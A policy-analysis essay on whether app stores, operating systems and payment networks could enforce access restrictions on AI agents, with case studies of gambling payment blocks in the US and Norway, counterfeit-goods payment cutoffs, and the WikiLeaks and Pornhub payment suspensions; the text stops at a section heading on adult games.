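# Can app stores, operating systems and payment networks restrict access to capable AI agents?

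## How intermediaries enforce rules, and what an AI agent passes through

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user through software, websites or accounts. A person might ask one to find a flight below a certain price, book it and put it in a calendar. The agent then depends on several companies besides its maker. An app store lists the app, an operating system gives it access to the calendar, and a bank processes payment for the subscription and the ticket. These companies are intermediaries, meaning that they stand between a provider and its users and can refuse to carry the provider's service. An intermediary, or a small group of them, forms a chokepoint when most use of a service has to pass through it.

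Governments have long used intermediaries to enforce rules. Telling a few card networks to refuse gambling payments, or two app stores to drop an app, takes less effort than finding every user or prosecuting a provider abroad. The same companies could enforce an access restriction on capable agents, meaning a rule on who may use them. Whether it would work depends on what each company can see and refuse, and on where people go after a refusal.

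### What makes a system an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an agent built on a large language model as a system that repeatedly plans a next step, acts with the tools it has and observes the result. A chatbot that answers and stops is not an agent under this definition. The paper divides an agent into a model, which plans; a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back; and a scaffold, the additional software that supplies tools and memory.

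*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria. It included only systems that could do most of a task on their own, break a broad goal into parts, change things outside the conversation (in practice, through write access to a computer) and handle loosely worded new tasks. Thirty widely used products met these criteria at the end of 2025.

Either definition is hard for a rule-maker to apply at the app store. ChatGPT Agent handles everything from simple questions to largely unattended work on websites in one chat window, so a reviewer who approves the chat app also approves the agent.

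### From the model to the purchase

The chain starts with the model. Most agents use a model hosted on its provider's servers, so the provider receives every step of a task as a request that it can answer or refuse. Almost all of the thirty products in the index relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. On that evidence, the narrowest point in the chain is the model provider rather than the app store.

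These providers already have most of the tools they need to refuse service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports, from the product documents of the same three companies, that all of them identify account holders, meter use, record the region that serves a request and can grant or deny access to individual customers. Two of the three offer a way to suspend or revoke a running deployment. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with a zero-retention option for some customers, and Google's standard period is 90 days. The paper distinguishes identifying account holders from the fuller "know your customer" checks that banks run. The recorded region shows where the provider routed a request and doesn't reveal the user's nationality.

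Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run the model on their own machines without going through the provider, so there is no account to close. Users can also train the model further. Ansari finds that this removes the controls inside the model, though outside controls, such as those on a cloud platform, can remain.

The company that builds the harness is often not the one that provides the model. HubSpot, which sells business software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models. Such a company can see its customers' tasks and close their accounts. The model provider may see only one business account sending many requests, which makes it hard for the provider to apply rules about individual users. Seven of the thirty products also have an open-source agent framework or harness. A technical user can run that software without the seller's consent, but if it uses a hosted model,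 the model's provider can still refuse its requests.

Next the user gets the agent from an app store or a website. The store sees the app file, the developer's identity and the customer's store account. It can decline to list the app or withdraw it later, but it does not see what the user later asks the agent. Opening the same service in a browser avoids the store, but apps made for a phone can offer features and performance that web apps cannot (Bergmayer 2020, *Tending the Garden*).

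*AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* (Bostoen and Krämer, 2024) lists what an agent on a phone needs: AI models, a chip that can run some of them on the device, cloud computing, access to the operating system and access to other companies' apps. In the paper's example, booking a trip may require the phone's location, calendar, maps and browser. Whoever controls the operating system can withhold any of these while leaving the agent's app in the store. Apple and Google have begun to use this power in their rules for agents.

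An agent can also work inside accounts that the user already holds. It then acts as the user's representative rather than as a separate app on the platform, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) centres its economic analysis on this distinction. The shop or airline sees a login and a browser session. It can cut off the session or close the account if it recognises the agent, but often it cannot tell that an agent is present. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the thirty products published stable identifiers that a website could check, and that six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, because the agent did not identify itself.

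A payment network restricts access to an agent when it refuses the user's payment for it. When the network instead refuses a purchase that the agent attempts, the user still has access to the agent, but the agent loses one thing it can do.

### How a phone controls which apps run

Apple's iOS and Google's Android make up nearly the whole US smartphone market. iOS has somewhat under 60 per cent and Android a little over 40, though the shares vary by a few points depending on whether they are measured by web traffic, sales or subscribers. A rule that bound both companies would cover almost every phone in the country, but not laptops, where most people can install software from anywhere.

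Control begins with app review. Apple's reviewers, a mix of people and AI, handled 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23 per cent, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Much of this work is quality control. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, in 1,354,418 rejections, and its legal rules in 495,673. Some deceptive apps still get through, as MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes. Agents are also harder to review because a provider can change the model on its servers after approval without changing the app that the reviewer examined.

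Code signing makes app review enforceable, since developers could bypass review if phones ran any file they received. Apple verifies a developer's real-world identity and issues a certificate, which the developer uses to sign the app digitally. The core of the operating system blocks code that lacks a valid signature, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. The signature also makes any later tampering detectable.

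Sandboxing limits what a running app can do. Each app has its own directory, cannot read files stored by other apps, and can reach anything else only through services the operating system provides. Signed permissions, called entitlements, determine which user data and features it may use. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* presents these limits as protection against malicious apps. They also prevent a sandboxed agent from operating someone's banking app unless Apple has built a service that allows it.

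Withdrawing an app from the store usually ends new downloads and updates but leaves existing copies on people's phones. Google can also remotely disable or uninstall an app through Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, and Apple can revoke a developer's certificate so that apps signed with it no longer open. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, anticipated this kind of control before the iPhone existed. He expected that once file-sharing networks left no central service to shut down, pressure would turn to software developers, who might have to design programs they could recall or alter after users had them.

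Apple removed 166,899 apps from its store in 2025, nearly all for fraud or because they were outdated. Government demands led to 2,045 removals, 1,213 of them in Russia. Apple removes these apps only in the country or region of the authority that demanded it, so customers of other countries' storefronts can still download them.

Sideloading, or installing an app from outside the official store, is the main way around these controls. In the United States, as in most places outside the EU, Apple requires iPhone apps to come from the App Store, except for software that businesses write for their own staff. Security Affairs' *Apple Blocks Over 2 Million Apps in 2025 Fraud Crackdown* reports that Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts in a single month to install or open apps from unapproved sources, though one persistent user can account for many attempts.

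Android has always allowed sideloading, but Google is phasing in a rule that any app on a certified Android device must come from a developer who has verified their identity and registered the app (Google, *Understanding Android developer verification*). The rule took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*) and is due to apply in the rest of the world in January 2027 (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*).

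Users can still install an unregistered app. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, the Google announcement of the procedure, describes the steps:

1. Turn on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. Confirm that nobody is coaching you through the process.
3. Restart the phone and log in again.
4. Wait one day, then confirm with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. Install the app, past a final warning.

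A user goes through this once and can leave the permission on indefinitely. Google designed the delay to stop scammers who keep a victim on the phone, and it may work well for that. But it delays a determined adult who wants a forbidden agent by only a day. Developers face a larger change, because Google will know who made most Android apps and will be able to cancel their registrations. Students and hobbyists can avoid the identity check if they share an app with no more than 20 devices.

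Bergmayer had proposed a similar system in 2020, in which people could bypass the store but run only signed code from known developers. He also suggested that more than one body could issue the signatures, whereas Google has kept that role for itself.

### How a card payment travels

A user who pays $20 a month for an agent gives a card number to the merchant, which is the agent's provider. The merchant sends a payment request to its acquirer, the bank or processor that handles card payments for the seller. The acquirer passes the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. The issuer checks the account and approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns along the same path within seconds. The money moves later, from the issuer through the network to the acquirer and then to the merchant, minus fees.

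Any of the companies on these payment rails can stop the sale. If an acquirer turns a merchant away, the merchant cannot make card sales until it finds another acquirer. A network sets rules for acquirers and issuers and can penalise those that break them, so a change in network policy affects merchants around the world. An issuer can decline a single payment or a whole class of payments.

Card issuers have little information when deciding whether to approve a payment. The issuer knows who the cardholder is and sees the merchant's name and country, the amount, and the merchant category code, a four-digit code for the type of business. It does not normally see what was bought. The same code for software sellers can cover both an AI agent and a photo editor. If the user subscribes inside an iPhone app, Apple usually collects the money, and the bank sees Apple as the merchant. An agent that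 is free to use involves no payment to block. When an agent buys something with the user's card, the code describes the shop but doesn't show that software placed the order. The card networks' new systems for agents are meant to provide that information.

### When the law should enlist a third party

The standard account of this question comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined the liability of private parties who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He had lawyers and accountants in mind. Zittrain carried the argument over to internet companies and quotes the four conditions that Kraakman laid down, which amount to these:

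1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. The intermediary lacks enough private reason to stop it anyway.
3. The intermediary can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can lead the intermediary to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties.

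A US company that offers a hosted agent is easy to find and has money to lose, so a government can usually act against it directly. The case for making app stores and banks enforce the rules is stronger where the provider is abroad, has no assets or is a loose group of volunteers. Similarly, in a model by Spier (2023), platform liability is useful when harmful firms cannot pay for the harm they do, but unwarranted otherwise.

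Spier and Van Loo (2025) dispute the belief that market pressure makes platforms police themselves, partly because platforms can earn money from bad actors. Phone makers that offer their own assistants may have the opposite incentive, to turn away rivals that no rule requires them to exclude.

Reliability is the hardest requirement to meet with AI agents. In Kraakman's wording, an intermediary's power depends on the wrongdoer's other options, and a blocked user may be able to use a website, a sideloaded app or an open-weight model instead.

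How much an intermediary has to know depends on its role. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing; bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds; and chaperones, who watch and influence a client over a long relationship. An app store or an acquirer can serve adequately as a bouncer. Only the companies that run the model and the agent software see enough of the agent's work to act as chaperones, and they would have to read their customers' requests to do so.

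### What a restriction might turn on

Governments could restrict agents on several different grounds, and each ground calls for a different fact.

| Ground | What someone must establish | Who is best placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The user's age band | The app store or operating system, which can pass apps an age signal |
| Nationality | The user's citizenship | A bank or model provider that has checked an identity document |
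| Licensed provider | Whether the maker is on an official list | The app store or the acquirer |
| Capability level | What the model behind the agent can do | The model provider and outside testers |
| Purpose | What the user is trying to achieve | The model provider or the agent company, from the requests |

A licence rule is the easiest to enforce because it only requires comparing a name with a list. Capability is much harder for a store to judge, because an app does not have to reveal which model it uses, and nine of the thirty indexed products let customers choose among several providers' models. Purpose is harder still to judge, because a network's owner and a thief can make the same request to test it for weaknesses.

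The company that knows the relevant fact is often not the one that can act on it. A bank may have seen the user's passport but cannot tell an agent subscription from one for other software. The model provider knows what it is selling, but Ansari's survey indicates that it asks for identity documents only in certain circumstances.

### How much use a refusal prevents

Three quantities allow a rough comparison between one chokepoint and another. Let *c* be the share of use that passes through the intermediary, *d* the share of that use which the intermediary detects and blocks, and *s* the share of blocked users who turn to substitution, reaching the same or an equivalent service by another route. Then

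use prevented = *c* × *d* × (1 − *s*).

In a hypothetical case, an app store carries 90 per cent of the use of some kind of agent, it finds and blocks 80 per cent of what it carries, and 30 per cent of the blocked users go elsewhere (*s* = 0.3). The rule then prevents about half of the use (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). Perfect detection would raise that only to 63 per cent. If instead a good substitute appeared and *s* rose to 0.8, the figure would drop to about 14 per cent, even though the store's detection rate had not changed.

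The formula treats all use as equal, which probably makes intermediaries look more effective than they are. People who want an agent for something seriously harmful are probably more willing than others to sideload an app or set up an open-weight model. A refusal could then stop half of all use but much less than half of the use that worried the government. The shares also change over time, because users who learn to avoid a store lower *c* for the next rule.

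Overblocking, which means refusing activity that the rule was not meant to cover, needs a separate count. It makes up a larger share of refusals when violations are rare. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 500 of the 100,000 apps in a store break a rule, and that review catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The store correctly removes 450 apps, misses 50, and removes 1,990 lawful ones (2 per cent of 99,500), so fewer than one removal in five is correct. For correct removals to outnumber wrong ones, the error rate on lawful apps would have to fall below about 0.45 per cent.

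Actual error rates are hard to find. Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals in 2025 and restored 423 apps, or 1.6 per cent. Apple says the figure is low because most of the apps were illegal or fraudulent. That may well be right, but Apple is judging its own decisions, and a developer with a lawful app and little money may never appeal.

Penalties can make overblocking worse. An intermediary that is penalized for every violator it misses, but not for rejecting lawful apps, has good reason to accept the 1,990 wrong removals. Spier finds that full liability can push a platform to spend too much on detection and removal, so the best rule may hold it liable for only part of the harm.

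## Gambling: blocking payments to offshore sites

Online gambling was an early test of whether payment companies could enforce a rule against providers abroad. In the early 2000s, many sites that took bets from Americans operated from overseas, but their customers paid with US cards and bank accounts. Congress targeted these payments in 2006. Norway followed in 2010 but came to rely on a different method. Its regulator has published far more about the results.

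### The 2006 Act

The US Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act makes it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept card payments, cheques or electronic transfers for unlawful internet gambling. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and, for an organisation, a fine of $500,000. *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) and Its Implementing Regulations* (Yeh and Doyle, 2010) explains that other federal and state laws determine which gambling is unlawful. The same bet can therefore be legal in one state and illegal in another. The Act exempts some fantasy sports contests, and it exempts bets within a single state if that state's law requires age and location checks.

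The Act told the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for payment companies, which had until June 2010 to comply. The rules do not ask a bank to judge each bet. They ask it to find out what its business customers do, and they describe steps that count as compliance:

1. When a business opens an account, the bank assesses the risk that it takes internet bets.
2. If the bank cannot call that risk minimal, the business must certify that it runs no internet gambling.
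3. A business that does take bets must document its legal authority. It must also supply an outside certificate that its systems keep it within the law, including on age and location.
4. The bank notifies all its business customers that it does not allow payments for unlawful gambling.

These checks only work on a gambling business that has an account with a US institution, and an offshore casino can bank abroad. For cheques, wire transfers and automated transfers between accounts, the rules put duties mainly on the institution that deals directly with the gambling business. The rules exempted US banks that send a customer's money overseas, because such a transfer carries so little information about its purpose that the two agencies saw "no reasonably practical steps" those banks could take.

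The agencies also considered publishing a list of unlawful gambling companies, similar to the US lists of sanctioned drug traffickers and terrorists, but decided against it. They would have had to interpret gambling laws that other bodies enforce. Payments might also go to a name that was not on the list, and companies could change their payment details quickly, soon making the list outdated.

### What code 7995 can identify

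Card networks got no exemption, because their payments carry a merchant category code. The acquirer assigns the code when it signs up the merchant, and gambling's code is 7995. The customer's bank can refuse every payment marked 7995 without knowing anything about the site. The agencies expected card companies to prefer to block payments this way.

A gambling merchant can avoid a block on merchant code 7995 by getting itself classified as another kind of shop. The block also stops lawful bets, because the code identifies the type of business and not its legal status. When New Jersey's licensed online casinos opened in 2013, some banks declined their customers' card deposits. State lotteries that sold tickets online had the same problem. The card networks later created separate codes for US government-owned lotteries (7800), licensed online casinos (7801) and licensed horse and dog racing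 (7802), so a bank can now approve those payments and still refuse 7995.

Nothing obliges banks and card companies to process payments for lawful gambling. Some payment operators had told the agencies that they avoided all gambling, lawful or not, because the profit did not justify the risk. The agencies concluded that the Act gave them no power to overrule such a decision. Yeh and Doyle also describe a bill that would have licensed online gambling nationally and protected financial institutions that served the licensees. A House committee approved it in July 2010, but it never became law. Banks and card companies could therefore still choose which lawful gambling to serve. Card networks have also used this freedom against sellers of lawful content.

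Payment networks already have a merchant category code for gambling, but they would have to create one for AI agents before they could block payments in the same way. Sellers of forbidden agents would then have a strong incentive to keep using the ordinary software code.

### Who left the US market and who stayed

*Unintended Consequences Linger 15 Years After UIGEA Enactment* (Batt, 2021) reports that several large listed gambling companies withdrew from the US market after the Act passed. PartyGaming, listed on the London Stock Exchange, paid $105 million in 2009 to settle with US prosecutors over its business before the Act. NETeller, a payment company, had reportedly handled more than $10 billion in gambling money between US customers and offshore sites. It agreed to stop its US operations, pay $136 million and return another $96 million to customers.

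PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker stayed in the US market. Three days after the Act became law, Absolute Poker announced that it would continue, saying that Congress had "no control over" its payments. By 2011 the three companies were the largest internet poker businesses operating in the United States.

In April of that year, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2011) announced charges of bank fraud, money laundering and illegal gambling against eleven people, including the companies' founders. Prosecutors alleged that most US banks and card issuers would not process poker payments, and that the companies had tricked them into doing so. Players' payments allegedly appeared in bank records as purchases from hundreds of nonexistent online shops. Banks found and closed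 many of the accounts. By late 2009, according to the charges, the companies and their payment processors were offering to invest in a few small, financially troubled banks in return for knowingly handling the payments. The announcement noted that the charges were accusations.

If the allegations are right, the code worked when merchants used it honestly, and banks also caught much of the disguised traffic. Billions of dollars still got through in the years before the charges. A criminal case then stopped the three companies, with the government seizing five domain names and freezing about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries. PokerStars and Full Tilt later signed agreements that barred deposits from US players but let the companies operate elsewhere, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

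Batt reports that offshore gambling had continued "largely without interruption" until those charges and that illegal sites were still thriving in 2021. The article relies on gambling lawyers and lobbyists rather than measurements, and licensed companies have an interest in complaining about offshore rivals. Its account of who benefited is easier to check. DraftKings and FanDuel built large customer databases under the exemption for fantasy sports. When the Supreme Court allowed states to legalise sports betting in 2018, both companies had existing customers to whom they could offer it.

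### Norway names the accounts

Norway has banned payments to and from unlicensed gambling companies since June 2010. Only Norsk Tipping and Norsk Rikstoto may offer online casino games or sports and horse betting there. *Gambling law update*, by the Norwegian lawyers Langseth and Klevmo, notes that residents who play on a foreign site break no law. The ban instead requires banks to stop a payment once they know it is for unlicensed gambling. They may know this from the payment's code, 7995, from the customer, or from an order by the gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet, to refuse the payment.

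Foreign companies soon used other codes. In 2015 the regulator sent banks the names of 11 payment companies that, in its view, handled only or mainly deposits to unlicensed gambling and avoided code 7995. It did not have enough information to order blocks on particular accounts, so it encouraged the banks to act on their own. In 2017 it ordered blocks on seven accounts, five of which belonged to payment companies rather than gambling operators.

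A payment company can also have lawful customers, which led to a complaint to the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2020), which checks Norway's compliance with European single-market rules. The complainants argued that banks would probably block the listed accounts entirely, although the order covered only gambling payments. The Authority rejected the complaint. The companies named in 2015 had produced no evidence of other business when the regulator asked, and the regulator had lifted the 2017 order for three companies that stopped serving unlicensed gambling. The Authority seems to have relied on the parties' statements rather than records of refused payments, so its decision is weak evidence of how many lawful payments the banks refused.

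The regulator, Lotteritilsynet (2024), checked 37 banks and found that most applied account orders within one working day, after which activity on the named accounts largely stopped. But one bank reported very few refused payments because gambling companies changed accounts as soon as an order came out, a pattern the regulator had also seen. It now thinks the main effect of an account order is to put gambling companies to the trouble and expense of changing accounts.

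The regulator can also issue an order that names a company instead of an account, if the company has switched accounts or used the wrong card code. These orders stop more payments. One bank took over two months to apply an order against a Lithuanian payment company, but then refused 1,372 card payments.

In August 2026, the Norwegian regulator Lotteritilsynet ordered banks to refuse gambling payments involving five accounts of Quickbyte Global, a payment company with an Estonian address (*Vedtak med pålegg om å avvise betalingstransaksjoner til og fra pengespill*, 2026). Banks had been sending tips about the company since at least the summer of 2025, roughly a year before the order. The regulator issued its first warning, about two accounts, in May 2026, and banks then reported three more. During 2025, the first two accounts paid people in Norway between 2 million and 16 million kroner a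 month, in 1,000 to 2,500 separate payments, but received no more than about 15,000 kroner a month from individuals. These two accounts were evidently used to pay out winnings, and players must have made most of their deposits some other way.

Cryptocurrency is one way around payment blocks. Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om å avvise betalingstransaksjoner til og fra utenlandske pengespill* (2022) concerns Quickbit, a Swedish company that offered cryptocurrency services. The regulator considered Quickbit probably one of the largest channels for deposits to unlicensed gambling in Norway. Casino marketing sites recommended it to players whose banks might stop their payments. It is unclear how much gambling has moved to cryptocurrency since then.

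### Banks that question their customers

The banks' own checks appear to stop more gambling payments than the regulator's orders do. Some banks flag all payments to and from Malta, where many gambling companies operate, and at least one reviews them by hand before they go through. Others look for frequent small card payments, or for money that arrives and leaves quickly. A bank that suspects gambling usually contacts the customer. If the payments continue, it may block the card, and some banks end the relationship with the customer.

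Lotteritilsynet, Norway's gambling regulator, surveyed banks in autumn 2024. Of the banks that answered, 92 per cent said they asked customers whether payments were for gambling, and 40 per cent said they refused payments to gambling sites without waiting for an order. Half thought the ban had a large effect on outgoing payments. *Informasjonsbrev til norske banker* (2024), which reports these answers, gives no count of lawful payments, such as transfers to family in Malta, that banks delayed or refused by mistake.

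Asking the customer has an advantage over silent refusal because it can inform players of the law. About half of Norwegians do not know that only the two monopolies may offer online casino games and sports betting, and the regulator says that many players switch or stop once their bank explains the rule. The block has much less effect on players who already know the rule and want to use the foreign site anyway.

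### Website blocking as a second barrier

Since 2025 the regulator has also been able to order internet providers to block gambling sites. The block works through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into its network address, so visitors see a notice instead of the casino. Visitors can get around the block by using a different DNS service. By March 2026 Norwegian providers were blocking 238 sites.

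The regulator may block a site only if it aims its gambling at Norway. Langseth and Klevmo report that the regulator now treats miscoded card payments as proof of this, arguing that a site which hides gambling payments from Norwegian banks must be seeking Norwegian customers. So a company that miscodes payments to get around the payment ban gives the regulator grounds to block its website.

Website blocking can be slow. Denmark's gambling authority took 9.2 months on average to ask an internet provider to block an illegal site after identifying it, according to *The Danish Gambling Authority's efforts regarding online gambling for money* (2025) by Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office. The report covers 425 sites that the authority identified between 2020 and 2024. Providers usually refuse, so the authority then has to take them to court, which adds to the delay.

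### Did less money go offshore?

The regulator estimated that unlicensed companies earned 1.3 billion kroner (about €110 million) from Norwegian players in 2024, down 18 per cent from the year before. Focus Gaming News' *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?* reports that their share of the riskiest casino-style games fell from 35 per cent to between 22 and 28 per cent. Lotteritilsynet's *Norske pengespel 2024* (2025) instead gives this as their share of all games in which foreign sites compete with the monopolies, which is a broader group.

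The next estimate, in Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), was higher. It puts unlicensed revenue for 2025 at about 1.9 billion kroner, within a range of 1.7 to 2.1 billion, and the foreign share of competing games at about 31 per cent. The regulator warns against comparing the two years because it had to change its method. It lost its revenue figures from foreign companies that targeted Norway when those companies left, and it now relies partly on estimated web traffic, which also includes teenagers' visits to sites that take bets in video-game items.

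Other indicators from 2025 point in different directions:

| Indicator | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who had played on foreign sites, quarterly surveys | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| People aged 15 and over who had done so, half-yearly surveys | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| First-time calls to the gambling helpline | 391 | 562 |

Online casino games accounted for nearly all of the increase in calls, and about two-thirds of the casino calls concerned foreign operators only.

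Even a clear fall in offshore gambling would not show how much payment blocking had contributed, because Norway was also restricting advertising, blocking websites and working with Google and Facebook against gambling adverts. Norsk Tipping, the state monopoly, doubled its online casino customers to 400,000 in about five years. *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, cites an industry estimate that Norwegian spending outside the monopoly fell from €600 million to €200 million, but it lists payment blocking alongside marketing restrictions and loss limits. The payment ban covered the whole country from the start, so there is no unaffected group of Norwegian players to compare with.

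Lotteritilsynet believes that the payment ban has "probably" done more than any other measure, and reports that many payment and gambling companies left Norway because of it. That is plausible, though the regulator is judging its own work. But in 2023, 13 years after the ban began, foreign companies still held about a third of the competing market. If the ban caused the later fall, it must have done so through stricter enforcement or in combination with the measures added around it.

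A 2023 scoping review found only 14 publications on blocking gambling sites or payments, and none of them evaluated how well payment blocking works. Two tested website blocks. In Greece, internet providers were blocking between 22 and 100 per cent of the addresses on the official list.

The Norwegian data offer weak evidence that the players who remain offshore gamble more heavily. In the regulator's 2025 surveys, 10 per cent of online casino players had last played on a foreign site. Norsk Tipping puts its share of casino revenue at 65 per cent, which leaves about 35 per cent for foreign companies. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the average player on foreign sites loses nearly five times as much as the average player at home. But they come from different methods, and the survey included only 149 casino players. The ban may have moved many occasional players to the monopoly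 while missing a good part of the heavy gambling it was meant to prevent.

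## Content: card networks and processors cutting off sellers

The data on payment blocking are better for counterfeit goods than for gambling, because researchers bought counterfeits and saw which banks received the payments.

### Tracing spam to a few banks

Much of the email spam of 2010 advertised pills, fake luxury watches or pirated software. The spammers usually worked on commission for affiliate programmes, which ran the online shops and arranged payment and delivery. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and grouped them by programme. They then tried to place 120 orders using prepaid Visa cards, and banks approved payment for 76. The card issuer told them which acquirer had requested each payment.

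Only 13 acquirers handled those 76 orders. Three banks took the payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods, weighted by spam volume. The weighting assumes that all of a programme's sites used the same bank, which the test orders supported with two exceptions.

Other parts of the business were also concentrated, with a single Russian company having registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar, while a new merchant account took days or weeks to open and few banks wanted such customers. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months, and many programmes switched banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared in the study.

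Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US card issuers refuse certain kinds of online payment to a short list of foreign banks. Test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than sellers could find new banks. The plan relied on payments carrying the correct merchant category code, as every software order and 85 per cent of the pharmacy orders did at the time.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

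Card networks and brand owners soon tried something similar through the sellers' banks instead of the buyers'. A drug or software company would make a test purchase from a site selling fakes and send the evidence to the card network. The network identified the seller's bank, known as the acquirer, and told it to act or face fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years during this period. The researchers completed 429 orders through 30 banks and obtained the dates and targets of about 170 complaints.

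An account that received a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked where the programme's next order went, and compared the accounts that had received complaints with others that fell out of use without one.

| Next order after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
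| No further order succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks much more often than to stop selling. Changing banks was still expensive. A bank that accepts high-risk merchants commonly holds back a tenth of their revenue for three to six months, and a programme that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

Of the 16 software sellers' accounts that drew complaints, 6 led to no further successful order. For pharmacies it was 4 of 32, a lower rate than for pharmacy accounts without complaints. These numbers are small, and a refused order didn't always mean that a seller had lost its bank, because some sellers had learned to recognise the researchers' orders. But messages from inside the trade support this difference between software sellers and pharmacies. One large software maker had pursued every programme and every replacement account, and in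 late 2011 a participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed. Complaints about pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies were richer and better organised.

The surviving sellers adapted in several ways:

- They screened customers to keep out investigators. Some pharmacies telephoned first-time buyers or demanded a photo ID, and one affiliate complained that only about 10 per cent of orders now went through.
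- They dropped the products of whichever company was complaining. Only the owner of a brand could bring a complaint, so two software programmes kept their banks while still selling other companies' software.
- They disguised their payments. Nearly 90 per cent of pharmacy payments had carried the correct code in 2010. After Visa classed those codes as high-risk, miscoding rose to almost half and then to nearly 70 per cent. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency.
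- They tried PayPal, Western Union and Bitcoin, mostly without success.

Cards had brought in more than 95 per cent of one large online pharmacy's revenue, and customers did not readily follow sellers to other payment methods, so *c* was high and *s* was low in the earlier formula. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) reports a similar result for "booters", services that knock websites offline for a fee. Cutting off their payments could limit their activity and make it riskier for them to accept money.

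A company selling a forbidden AI agent by subscription would depend on card payments in much the same way. Judging by the software campaign, someone would have to keep buying the agent and reporting each new account. Trademark owners did this because the fakes cost them sales, but it isn't obvious who would do it for an AI agent.

### WikiLeaks, 2010

The counterfeiters were clearly breaking the law, but payment companies have also cut off organisations whose activity was lawful, partly lawful, or not ruled on by any court.

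WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables in November 2010. The State Department's legal adviser told WikiLeaks in a letter that it held the documents in violation of US law, and Senator Joe Lieberman publicly urged companies to stop serving it. In early December PayPal shut the account that collected donations for WikiLeaks, citing its policy against promoting illegal activity. Mastercard and Visa suspended payments within days, and Mastercard cited a rule against facilitating illegal acts. Bank of America followed later that month. The companies acted without a court order. In January 2011 the Treasury turned down a congressman's request to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list because the department lacked the evidence to do so.

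The cables stayed online, but donations fell. WikiLeaks said in a fundraising appeal that it had lost 95 per cent of its revenue, and it paused publication in October 2011 to raise money. Supporters could still send bank transfers and, from 2011, bitcoin.

The networks offered WikiLeaks no hearing, but DataCell, an Icelandic company that processed the donations, was able to challenge one of the refusals under a contract. It sued Valitor, Visa's partner in Iceland, for ending their agreement. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled for DataCell in April 2013, more than two years after the cut-off began.

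### Pornhub, 2020

In December 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of rape and child sexual abuse on Pornhub, a free site that accepted uploads from anyone. Campaigners had spent months asking card companies to stop serving the site. Six days after the column, Mastercard said its own investigation had found unlawful content, which its rules prohibit, and ended the use of its cards on the site. Visa suspended payments while it investigated.

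Pornhub then removed every video from an unverified uploader, roughly ten million videos and most of its library. The removal no doubt took down a great deal of illegal material that the site's moderation had missed, along with lawful videos whose makers had never verified their identity. Nobody has published a count of either.

Pornhub survived because most of its revenue came from advertising. Verified performers who sold videos there lost their card income, though nobody had accused them of anything. They had no contract with Visa or Mastercard under which to appeal. Visa soon restored payments on the parent company's studio sites but not on Pornhub. Both networks also cut off the company's advertising arm in August 2022, after a federal judge allowed an abuse victim's lawsuit against Visa to go ahead.

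Mastercard responded to the episode with a general rule in 2021. Banks that serve adult sites must now ensure that the sites verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in a video, and review material before publishing it. Few legislatures had required as much, and the rule applied wherever a site accepted Mastercard.

### Adult games on Steam and itch.io, 2025

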